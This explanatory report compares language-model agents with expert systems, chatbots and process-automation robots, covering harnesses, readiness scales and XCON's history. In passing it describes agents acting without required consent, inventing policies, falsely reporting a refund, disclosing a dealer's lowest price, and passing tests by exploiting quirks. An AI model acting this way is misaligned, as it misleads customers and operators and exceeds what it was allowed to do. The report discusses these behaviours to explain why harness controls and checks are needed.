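# How mature language-model agents are, and how fast they are improving compared with earlier software

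## What language-model agents are and what software came before them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a sequence. The model itself only produces text, but other software can act on that text to search a database, edit a file or issue a refund, then return the result to the model so it can choose the next action. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and fix software, and companies also use agents for customer service and office administration.

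Businesses had software for some of this work before language models. Expert systems applied rules that specialists had helped to write down. Scripted chatbots and voice assistants matched a customer's words to a prepared response. Robotic process automation (RPA) repeated an office worker's clicks and keystrokes. The record of these programs is an obvious standard for judging agents, but a fair comparison has to start from how differently they work. The example of a single refund request illustrates most of the differences.

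### An agent handles a refund

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop for testing customer-service agents. The shop has a database of orders, a set of tools (small programs that read or change the database) and a written policy. One customer wants to return a steel water bottle priced at $54.04. Under the policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, the agent must first identify the customer by email address or by name and zip code. Before changing anything in the database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It must transfer the customer to a human if the request is outside what it can do.

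In one possible run, the software around the model sends it a single block of text containing the policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model outputs a question asking for an email address. The customer gives one, and the software adds it to the text and sends everything to the model again. This time the model outputs a tool call, a short structured line that names a look-up tool and the address to look up. The software runs the tool and appends the result. Another call fetches the order, which has already reached the customer. The model then writes a message proposing to take back the bottle and refund $54.04 to the credit card on file. Once the customer agrees, the model outputs a call to the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment method. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the model writes a closing line.

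No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. Each output depends on everything that has come back so far, so if the record had shown an order still waiting to ship, the same model with the same instructions could have offered to cancel it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle as planning, acting, observing and repeating, and they do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces outputs that would pass for planning if they came from a person.

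The loop also needs a way to stop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) lists the usual exit conditions, including an error, a maximum number of turns, and a reply from the model that contains no tool call. In the refund case, a reply with no tool call returns the conversation to the customer, whose next message starts the loop again.

### The model and the harness

The model in this example did not access the database itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls and no loop of its own. The model can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request. Engineers call this software the harness, though usage varies. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop, and call the software that supplies the tools and memory a "scaffold".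 Product documentation tends to use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic, for instance, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. The software must have a loop, and it must have tools that let the model observe and change something outside itself. It must also actively manage the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. For example, a regular customer may have hundreds of past orders, and the software has to select the relevant ones. Finally, it must have at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

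The simulated shop shows why the last condition matters. If the model tries to send the refund to a card that is not in the customer's profile, the tool rejects the call. But the requirement to wait for a "yes" appears only in the written policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could file the return without asking and still leave the database in the correct state.

An agent's behaviour therefore comes partly from the model's training, which the shop usually cannot alter, and partly from the instructions and tools, which it can. Suppose the agent starts filing returns without waiting for consent. The shop's engineers can reword the policy and have the new version running the same day. They can also rebuild the return tool so that it will not run until the system holds a recorded confirmation. De Macedo regards polite instruction as the weakest control and prefers to change the tool.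 Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) describes a coding agent that kept making mistakes with file locations written relative to its current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full locations, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model. If no instruction or tool can get round a weakness, the shop has to wait for the model's developer to train a better model, or switch to a competitor's.

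The model and the harness are hard to separate fully. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers now train leading models while they run in particular harnesses, so the harness becomes part of how the agent behaves. It also reports that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, because the model takes over work that used to need extra software. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused a fault, and a test score measures the two together.

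### The same request in older software

The task Yao and colleagues actually set is harder than the plain refund, which is too easy to show how the four kinds of software differ. The customer wants to return the bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules let a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. If only one is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent should say that the return saves $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64, then return the bottle and leave the other items alone. An agent needs nothing built specially for this case because the model receives the request, the rule and the prices as text, though it may still get the answer wrong.

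An expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) describes the design through MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. The knowledge base consists mostly of if-then rules. A shop's expert system for returns might include the rule "if the customer has received the order and has not returned or exchanged any of it, then a return is allowable". The inference engine links the rules together. MYCIN mainly worked backwards from a possible conclusion. It found the rules that led to that conclusion, checked their conditions and asked the user for any missing facts. A clerk using the shop's system would answer a few questions and receive a recommendation, and could ask which rules had produced it.

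Such a system draws all its conclusions from rules that people wrote, usually a specialist working with a "knowledge engineer" who encoded the specialist's knowledge. It could not handle the three-item request unless those people had written rules that covered it. The clerk would first have to translate the customer's message into facts that the rules use, and if no rule compares two possible savings, the system cannot make that comparison. The closing chapter of the MYCIN book, *Major Lessons from This Work*, recommends the method for narrow problems in a "closed world", where a bounded vocabulary covers every case. MYCIN itself looked for evidence about organisms on a fixed list of 120. To correct the refund system, a knowledge engineer edits or adds a rule, and in MYCIN such a change took effect at once. Changes become harder as rules accumulate, and OpenAI lists large, intricate rule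 sets that are costly to update and easy to break as one of the reasons to consider an agent instead.

A scripted chatbot accepts ordinary sentences, but it first reduces each message to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "request a refund" or "track a parcel". It does this with an intent classifier, a small statistical model that developers train on sample sentences for each category. The category selects a branch of a dialogue tree, a script of questions, look-ups and replies that a designer wrote in advance. On the refund branch, the bot asks for the order number, checks the delivery date and displays a prepared message. The classic voice assistants put speech recognition in front of a similar system.

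Given the request about the bottle, the bed and the chair, a basic classifier would pick the single most likely category. If it picks "refund", the bot processes the bottle and ignores the exchange. If no category scores high enough, the bot asks the customer to rephrase or transfers the chat to a person. To fix this, a conversation designer has to create a category for combined requests, collect sample sentences, retrain the classifier and write the new branch. The advantage of this design is that the bot cannot invent a refund policy, because someone at the company wrote every sentence it can display.

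An RPA robot starts work after a person or another program has approved the refund and entered it in a spreadsheet. The robot opens the order system, pastes the order number into the search box, clicks "Return", types the amount and copies the confirmation number back into the spreadsheet. A developer or trained employee has already recorded these steps or assembled them on screen. On many RPA and workflow platforms, they do this by connecting ready-made blocks in a graphical editor, as Weber (2026) describes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. An event or a schedule then starts the workflow, which typically runs unattended.

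The robot cannot use the customer's message, and a spreadsheet with columns for an order number and an amount has no place for "whichever saves me more". The problems the robot runs into usually come from changes on the screen, such as an unexpected pop-up or a button that the order system's supplier has moved. The robot may then halt with an error or type the amount into the wrong field. Whoever maintains it must re-record or edit the broken step, even though the refund procedure has not changed.

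### What changes with an agent

The older programs are narrow, and none of them can do a new kind of work until someone builds it in. They are also mostly repeatable. An expert system reaches the same conclusion when given the same facts, and an RPA robot makes the same clicks when shown the same screen. A trained intent classifier normally puts the same sentence in the same category, although it may put a paraphrase in a different one.

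Language-model agents can handle a wider range of tasks than earlier software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) notes that one agent framework, given suitable tools, can process invoices, answer customers or debug code, whereas a chess engine cannot drive a car. In exchange, according to the paper, agents are less predictable, and it is harder to see why they acted as they did. Because a model generates text by random sampling, an agent may take different actions even under identical conditions.

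The two generations also fail differently. When older software meets an unforeseen case, it often stops or follows its script to a wrong result, and a maintainer can usually find the line responsible. An agent nearly always produces some response. Sometimes that is what the company wanted. In another of the simulated tasks, a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, and the right response is to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking. But the same flexibility allows an agent to make up a policy or report a refund that never went through. De Macedo uses the false refund report to explain why a harness should check the real state of the system instead of relying on the model's output.

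### Fixed workflows with a model inside

Plenty of software falls between the two. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the path and language models fill in some of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A refund workflow might use one model call to sort incoming messages and another to extract the order number. Ordinary code would then check the date and issue the refund, and a last model call would write the email. To the customer this could look exactly like the agent described earlier, but the programmer's code would determine each next step. Weber's practical test for telling the two apart is whether the process fixes the number of model calls, as it does in a workflow but not in a coding agent.

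Product labels are only a rough guide to how a product works. Some of Anthropic's customers use "agent" for systems that follow a predefined path, and RPA suppliers have added model-driven blocks to their platforms, which users set up in areas called agent builders. A product with "agent" in its name may therefore be a conventional RPA sequence with one model call. Weber examined 22 systems and did find some pattern in the labels. Suppliers tended to use "copilot" for software that performs single steps while the user watches, and the newer label "agent" coincided with a move to longer sequences, where the model plans the steps and the user sees only the outcome. She chose the systems as illustrations, however, so her survey does not show how many products on the market fit the pattern.

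A workflow is often a good engineering choice. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job and says workflows are more consistent on well-defined tasks. But the label matters when a company reports that "agents" now handle its refunds, because much of the system's dependability may come from ordinary code. The message about the bottle, the bed and the chair would help distinguish a workflow from an agent. A workflow that sorts each message into a single category would send this one down the refund path and miss the exchange, as the scripted chatbot did, even if a very capable model did the sorting.

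## What it means for a software technology to be mature

A mature technology is one that people can depend on in ordinary use. Engineers, government buyers and market analysts have built several scales for judging maturity, and the same system can get very different grades because the scales measure different things. For example, a refund agent could pass every laboratory test before it has any customers, or be used by a million customers and still make errors often.

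### Technology readiness levels

The best-known scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), runs from 1 to 9. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. The European Commission later adapted the definitions slightly for its research funding. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied that version to AI in *AI Watch*, a report for the Commission.

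| Level | What the developers have shown | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Laboratory |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | Laboratory |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory |
| 4 | Basic components working together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting parts | Simulated or realistic conditions |
| 6 | A representative prototype | Simulated or realistic conditions |
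| 7 | A prototype at work in its intended setting | Real operations |
| 8 | A complete system that meets its specification | Real operations |
| 9 | The final system, proven in use | Real operations |

By these definitions, a refund agent that had passed its tests in the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues would be at about level 5 or 6. It would reach level 7 when a prototype handled requests from real customers, and level 9 once the finished product had worked in a shop's daily business. The scale records where a system has worked, but not its error rate or number of users. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that general use may expose flaws serious enough to force the withdrawal of even a level 9 system.

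Readiness is harder to rate for AI than for rockets, because the same name can cover a very narrow system or a very broad one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks and conditions a system has to handle. They estimated that expert systems were at level 9 for narrow subjects with fixed, hand-written knowledge, between 5 and 9 for narrow subjects where the knowledge kept changing, and at level 1 for broad knowledge and common sense. They rated the best systems of about 2020, so the last rating is out of date, but the method is still useful. *RAIL* (2026), which proposes an automatic classifier of AI readiness, draws on their work to argue that a readiness level means little until someone has specified the generality it applies to.

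### Scales for organisations, users and expectations

The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993) grades the organisation that makes the software on five levels. It began in 1986 with a request for a way to assess the US government's software contractors. At level 1, "initial", work is improvised and success depends on individuals. A level 2 organisation tracks costs and schedules well enough to repeat its successes on similar projects, and at level 3 all its projects follow versions of one documented process. A level 4 organisation also measures its process and products in detail, and at level 5 it uses those measurements to keep improving. Paulk, who produced this version of the model, calls a process mature when an organisation has explicitly defined it and manages, measures and controls it effectively.

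Organisations at level 1, the lowest grade, often make software that works, although it may be late and over budget. In 1993, the institute knew of too few organisations at the two highest levels, 4 and 5, to draw general conclusions about them.

Adoption curves plot the share of potential users who have taken up a technology over time. They are typically S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised them in the 1960s. A high position on the curve shows that many people found the technology worth having despite its faults, but it does not show how they use it. For example, a company counts as an adopter whether its agent drafts replies for staff to approve or issues refunds on its own.

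The research firm Gartner describes its hype cycles as a picture of the maturity and adoption of technologies, but the curve traces expectations. They climb from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Many people read the curve as a forecast that a technology in the trough will reach the plateau. The blogger David Gerard objects that the cycle is not a natural law and has no empirical studies behind it, and that advocates of failed technologies use it to argue that success is inevitable. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" in its reports. They still thought that patterns of peak, disappointment and recovery were worth studying within other models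 of how technologies develop. But neither disappointment nor enthusiasm about agents in a given year is evidence of which way expectations will move next.

### Four indicators that can come apart

Dissatisfaction with any single scale is common among people who assess AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which concerns military systems, argues that readiness levels give an incomplete picture and quotes a national security commission that found older test methods "not sufficient" for AI. For a comparison of agents with earlier software, it helps to keep four indicators separate:

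- Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time.
- Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does those things.
- Deployment is use in real operations, as distinct from trials and demonstrations.
- Iteration speed is how quickly developers find and fix faults and get better versions to users.

The established scales cover capability, reliability, deployment and iteration speed unevenly. TRLs partly measure both capability and deployment, while adoption curves measure only deployment. The Capability Maturity Model comes closest to measuring iteration speed, though it gives more weight to orderly change than to quick change. None of them measures reliability directly, which is a serious gap for agents. An agent that handles a complicated return correctly six times out of ten is clearly capable of the task, but few shops would let it work unsupervised.

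Good behaviour in tests is not enough for deployment. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that a capable agent may lack monitoring, a responsible owner or a way to undo a bad release. An agent needs both these safeguards and the ability to do its task before it is ready.

Unlike the other criteria, iteration speed can count for or against maturity. A payroll program may change rarely because its developers have already removed most of the faults, while a new product may change every week because it still has so many. Quick repair is valuable in both cases, but many releases do not show that a product has become dependable.

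The indicators could still be combined into one score. The *RAIL* paper describes an earlier scheme, by Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues, that sets overall readiness to the lowest score on any of several dimensions. This is safer than averaging, which would let excellent performance make up for a missing safeguard. But two systems can get the same low score for different reasons and need different remedies.

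### Three hard cases

Robot vacuum cleaners are dependable and common, but they do only one job. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rate them at TRL 9 and explain that manufacturers reached that level by limiting the task to floors and the movements to simple paths. A robot that also picked up objects, put them back and wiped shelves with people and pets around would rate much lower. The vacuum cleaner is mature, but because its scope is narrow, its success is limited evidence about household robots in general. The same caution applies to an RPA robot that has copied order numbers without trouble for years.

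A system can also be widely used while people still have to check its work. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes a hypothetical agent, CarLogic, that negotiates car sales online but needs a manager's approval for every deal. The idea came from a real incident in 2023, when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1. Under the approval rule, such a promise would not bind the dealer.

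If every dealer in the country bought CarLogic, it would be at the top of its adoption curve, but managers would still be reading every contract. Their review could make the sales process dependable even if the agent was not. But it would take up their time, and it could not prevent mistakes CarLogic makes before a manager sees the deal. In the invented test results, for example, CarLogic sometimes tells the customer the lowest price the dealer would accept.

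The hardest case is an agent that changes faster than anyone can test it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes" for rating a single released version of an agent. The scale covers 40 engineering safeguards, such as a limit on how long the agent can run and human approval for consequential actions, and separately records the strength of the evidence for each. A rating lapses with the next release, and if it rests on test runs that depend on a particular model service, it also lapses when that service changes. If a developer releases a new version every two weeks and an independent test takes a month, every rating will describe a version that customers no longer use.

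The newest version of an agent may well be better than the certified one, but its users are relying on the trend of past improvement because that version hasn't been tested for certification. A buyer could ask for a frozen version and give up the improvements. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) offers a five-level scale for manufacturing systems that puts certified safety-critical operation above ordinary production use. A frozen agent might reach that top level, but one that keeps changing would probably stop at the level below. The buyer could also assess how the developer tests and releases its software, much as the Capability Maturity Model does. These processes change more slowly than the products, and the Software Engineering Institute expected most steps between that model's levels to take about two years.

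Grading agents is itself at an early stage. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for Algen.AI, tried their scale on 30 public agent projects, using language models as judges. They had only code and documentation, and a project can earn at most two stripes on that evidence. Seventeen projects received one stripe and one received two, while the evidence shown to the judges was too incomplete to place the other twelve. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. They have not yet validated the levels, so the trial is better evidence of how hard agents are to grade than of the quality of the 30 projects.

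### One maturity for agents, or one for each task

McGregor and colleagues rate agents separately on each task, using a scale from R0 to R5. At R0, research tests suggest that an agent may be able to do the task. R1 confirms that it can, and R2 confirms that it stays within its assigned work. R3 covers confidentiality, user control and unusual circumstances. An agent at R4 also resists attack, and R5 adds qualities such as predictability and the ability to explain its actions. Because there are thousands of tasks, the group would build a rigorous test for a task only after agents had done well on existing research tests.

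In December 2025 no agent had clearly done well enough to move beyond R0. The group looked at airline booking, retail orders and telephone support, measured by success in four consecutive runs, and found performance too low on all three. A simulated vending machine business was a possible exception. The group expected agents to move beyond R0 before long, so these year-old results may no longer hold. Its rule for interpreting research tests is more durable. An agent that fails a test probably cannot do the task, but one that passes may only have exploited a quirk of the test.

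A shop deciding whether to automate refunds needs to know how mature agents are at handling refunds, so for that purpose maturity has to be judged task by task. But maturity at one task is less independent of maturity at others than it was for older software. A better language model can improve an agent's work on refunds, travel bookings and computer code at once, whereas adding rules about infections to MYCIN did not help any software process refunds. McGregor and colleagues expected the market to divide into general platforms and products built for specific tasks. Because a platform's readiness falls as the range of work widens, it makes sense to describe it with a curve rather than a single level.

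Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that a steep drop in that curve points to a need for new fundamental research, while a flat line at a middling level may point to obstacles in safety, usability or public expectations. They warn that individual cases can differ. The curve dropped steeply for expert systems. It looks flatter for agents because one agent can attempt many kinds of tasks, but attempting a task is weak evidence that the agent is ready to do it.

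### Models, products and working practices

Reports of progress often switch between the maturity of a model, a product and a working practice. A mature model behaves predictably on the tasks its developer supports. A mature product combines a model with a tested harness, including limits on what the agent may do, monitoring and a way to return to an earlier version. In a mature working practice, staff know which requests to give the agent, who approves exceptions and who deals with the customer when something goes wrong. Existing maturity schemes divide in a similar way. A review by Naik and colleagues found that some assess the agent and others assess the organisation that adopts it.

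Progress in one can set back another. If the shop replaces its model with a stronger one, the refund agent may handle more requests, but instructions written around the old model's behavior may no longer work. Staff who had learned where the old agent made mistakes have to learn where the new one does. In the dealership, by contrast, a sound practice makes an unreliable agent usable.

### Readiness levels applied to industrial agents

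*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied readiness levels to a whole field of research. Foundation models are a broad class of AI models that includes large language models. In September 2025 the team searched four databases for work published since 2020 and found 2,341 distinct publications. They first screened these with help from a language model, then assessed the full texts of those that remained. They kept 88 that described a concrete implementation or case study in which a foundation model took part in decisions, in areas from power grids to chip design.

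The researchers sorted these publications into three bands of readiness. Many did not state a level, so the researchers often inferred one from how the developers had evaluated the system. Fourteen publications (15.9%) were in the research band, TRL 1 to 3. Sixty-six (75.0%) described laboratory prototypes or early validation, at TRL 4 to 6. Only eight (9.1%) reached TRL 7 to 9, and these are not necessarily all finished products, since level 7 requires only a prototype in real operating conditions.

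Henkel and colleagues conclude that laboratory demonstrations are quick to build but harder to put into operation. That is plausible, but the field's youth could produce much the same distribution. Eighty of the 88 publications date from 2024 or 2025, which left little time to turn a prototype into a working plant. Henkel and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may keep successful systems confidential, and that their own selection rules removed purely conceptual work from the lowest band. The percentages describe published research up to September 2025 and do not measure the share of factories that use agents.

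The limitation mentioned most often in the review was narrow validation, such as tests only in simulation, with 44 of 308 mentions. Unstable or invented output and poor or scarce data had 33 each. Henkel and colleagues also compared the agents' purposes with those in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. Planning made up 35.6% of the recorded purposes in the earlier review but only 6.5% in the new one, while assisting human users rose from nothing to 30.9%. The two reviews selected their material differently, so the use of language models may not explain the whole shift. Henkel and colleagues suggest unreliable output as one possible reason for the fall in planning. An assistant can be less reliable than a planner and still be useful, provided that someone who knows the plant reads its advice before acting on it.

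## How expert systems, chatbots and process-automation robots fared

Expert systems, conversational assistants and robotic process automation (RPA) all reached everyday commercial use. Each had some success, but only at narrow tasks, and keeping the software working usually took more effort than its builders had expected. Expert systems are the best documented, because the developers of the best-known one published its rule counts, test results and staffing problems as they went along.

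### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose the parts of its VAX machines from a catalogue of about 400 components. A typical machine contained about 90 of them, so most orders were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Staff called technical editors checked every order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this work.

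In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building an expert system for the job. He called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first version took about three months of one person's work and had about 250 rules. It configured simple orders correctly but made mistakes on harder ones, and he guessed from these that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

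DEC's experts found the knowledge XCON was missing by looking at configurations it had got wrong and explaining what it should have done, because they could not simply list that knowledge. When reviewing one mistake, an expert often remembered several related exceptions, and McDermott wrote a rule for each.

In October and November 1979, six experts examined XCON's output for DEC's 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human editors normally worked out. XCON therefore configured at least 38 of the 50 orders (76%) correctly, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. During the test, McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the rules and component data after each batch of ten orders.

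DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980. From May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% right. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes. Three were faults in XCON: wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules. The other two were errors in the data that staff had entered and misunderstandings by the person filing the report. If each report concerned one order, XCON's own faults affected roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott attributed the poor results to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the orders a customer could place.

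Some complaints arose because XCON did not match how the factory worked. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and McDermott had designed XCON to add whatever was missing. In July 1980 a factory manager told him that this made XCON's diagrams less useful. The factory assembled what it could from the original order and added parts only after contacting the customer. McDermott and DEC's engineers changed XCON to configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts added and once without the components that needed them. Nobody had known this change was necessary until XCON was used in a factory, though it took less than a month of one person's time.

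The program also became untidy as it grew. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues put a total of about four months of work into rewriting it in a newer version of its programming language. They needed only about 500 rules to replace the original 750, partly because they could merge rules that overlapped. New features and corrections brought the total to about 850 by December.

### What it took to keep XCON correct

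XCON continued to grow after DEC's staff took it over in 1981. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside DEC, gives a total of 2,500 rules. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a later history, gives about 3,300 rules for November 1983, along with descriptions of 5,500 components. By 1987 the total had reached 6,200 rules, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

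| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| September 1979 | About 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | About 500 |
| December 1980 | About 850 |
| November 1983 | About 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Much of that was unavoidable, because DEC kept introducing new components and XCON was of little use for an order if it had no information about the parts. But the size of the rule base made each change harder. In 1981 McDermott had found it straightforward to add knowledge, because each rule specified the situations in which it applied. By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. DEC had developed another rule language, RIME, and was using it to write a successor.

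XCON also needed specialists to look after it. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12, including five to maintain and extend the rules and three to collect component data. The programmers took about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit reports that most of the group were DEC engineers with no expertise in AI, and that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

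DEC's experience with XCON did not carry over easily to its next project. When the company received XSEL, a related system that helped sales staff put orders together, XCON's maintainers had no time to work on it, so DEC had to train more people. It eventually set up a formal programme of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

DEC benefited a good deal from XCON. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 at 95 to 98% accuracy, and that it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and any estimate of savings depends on what DEC would have done without the program. DEC's continued investment is better evidence that XCON was worth having. Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) reviews a decade of work, by the end of which the company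 had a group of configuration systems.

Even at 98% accuracy, one order in 50 would have needed correction. McDermott had written in 1981 that DEC's staff accepted that XCON needed a long apprenticeship, but he doubted they had accepted that it would keep making mistakes afterwards. He wrote that people expected a finished program to have no bugs, whereas XCON was more like a human expert, who never stops learning. He was unsure whether a large company would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

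XCON needed far more upkeep than most expert systems. According to *AI memories*, a commentator's recollections of the period from Software Memories, any expert-system product could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but only a few systems had thousands. A smaller system in a field that changed slowly would have been much easier to maintain.

### Why the expert-system boom ended

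XCON helped convince other companies that expert systems were practical, and expectations rose quickly. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls that more than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in 1985, and that thousands tried to get into talks in rooms that held 500 or fewer. He reprints a market forecast from that year that annual revenue from expert systems would rise from $74 million in 1985 to $810 million in 1990. The forecast for the whole AI industry in 1990 was more than $4 billion.

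The expert-systems industry fell far short of the 1985 forecast, which had put 1989 sales at $570 million. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, estimates that American companies selling tools for building expert systems earned $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting. Given that growth, it is too simple to say that the market collapsed in the late 1980s. The forecast and the estimate for 1989 may not cover the same sales, and the newsletter's editors admitted that their method was "less than scientific". They also mentioned a competing report with estimates about twice as high, but even those would be well under half of the forecast.

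The companies in most trouble sold tools written in Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured, and workstations designed to run it. During 1987 and 1988 they found that very few customers wanted either. Large companies preferred expert systems that ran on their existing mainframes, where many employees could use them at once. Several tool companies closed, and others rewrote their products. But customers were becoming more confident. The newsletter's editors estimated that several hundred mid-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use for jobs such as running help desks and finding faults in equipment.

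The editors concluded that "the AI winter is over" and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990. Their forecast for 1989 gave reason for caution. They had predicted sales of 400 mainframe tools and 7,000 mid-sized ones, but later estimated actual sales at about 237 and 4,500.

In a telephone survey published in *MIS Quarterly* in 1995, Gill traced commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third were still thriving. The most important reasons for the losses were that users never accepted the system, developers left, the move from development to maintenance was difficult, or the company's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not seem to explain them.

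Gill classes these as managerial problems, but XCON's history suggests that they were partly technical too. If only a few specially trained people can safely change a program, losing one of them does far more damage than losing a programmer who works on ordinary software. A system that needs constant correction is also easy to cancel when priorities change.

Published accounts are more favourable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and reported that some had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. However, companies are more likely to publicise successes than failures, and an article about a working system does not show how long people kept using it. The survey is good evidence that expert systems could be useful in many areas of business, but Gill's follow-up is better evidence of how long they lasted.

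Expert-system technology survived under other names. Gaines says software companies absorbed its methods into "business rules" products, which let managers specify a company's procedures separately from the rest of its software. Neuron Data, a supplier of expert-system tools, became Blaze Software and used its technology for business rules. Product configuration, XCON's speciality, also became an ordinary category of software. In *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues place XCON among the early rule-based configurators, which preceded today's mainstream configuration software and the toolkits that companies use to sell made-to-order products.

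Some traditional expert systems were still doing well too. Gaines quotes an account from the drug company Eli Lilly of a system that monitored its fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks, the system was reliably reaching the same conclusions as the employee who had done the monitoring, and it freed 40 hours of his time each month. It paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or when its conclusion about a tank was uncertain, which limited the damage it could do in cases its builders had not foreseen.

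### Facebook's chatbots and M

Expert systems mostly served trained staff, while the chatbots of the 2010s served the public, who did not know what the software could handle. Facebook opened its Messenger app to other companies' bots in April 2016 so that customers could order flowers or follow the news in a chat window instead of installing each company's app. About a year later, it counted 100,000 bots.

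Most of these bots relied on scripts and fixed categories of request, and customers easily went beyond them. In February 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that Facebook's bots could handle only about 30% of requests without human help. The figure comes from a press report of internal results, so it cannot be applied to all 100,000 bots. Facebook's changes to the platform also suggest that free conversation was causing trouble. In 2017 it gave developers a permanent menu and allowed them to remove the text box. Removing it made the bots more dependable, because customers could only tap the choices on offer.

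Facebook had taken the opposite approach with its assistant, M, which it began testing in August 2015 with a small group of users in California. Users could ask M to book a restaurant, buy a present or run many other errands. Human contractors completed whatever the software could not, and Facebook hoped to train the software on their work. M could therefore handle a much wider range of requests than a scripted bot, but its staff costs would have risen with the number of users unless the software took over most of the work.

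That never happened. When Facebook closed M in January 2018, The Verge reported one insider's estimate that the software had never automated more than 30% of requests. This figure also comes from an unnamed source, but it is consistent with Facebook never offering M to the general public. Users could not see how much of the work the contractors did, so anyone who judged M by its results would have thought the software far more capable than it was.

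### Siri and Alexa

Voice assistants reached many more people. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa in its Echo speaker in November 2014. By 2017, 46% of American adults used a voice assistant, mostly on their phones, according to a Pew Research Center survey.

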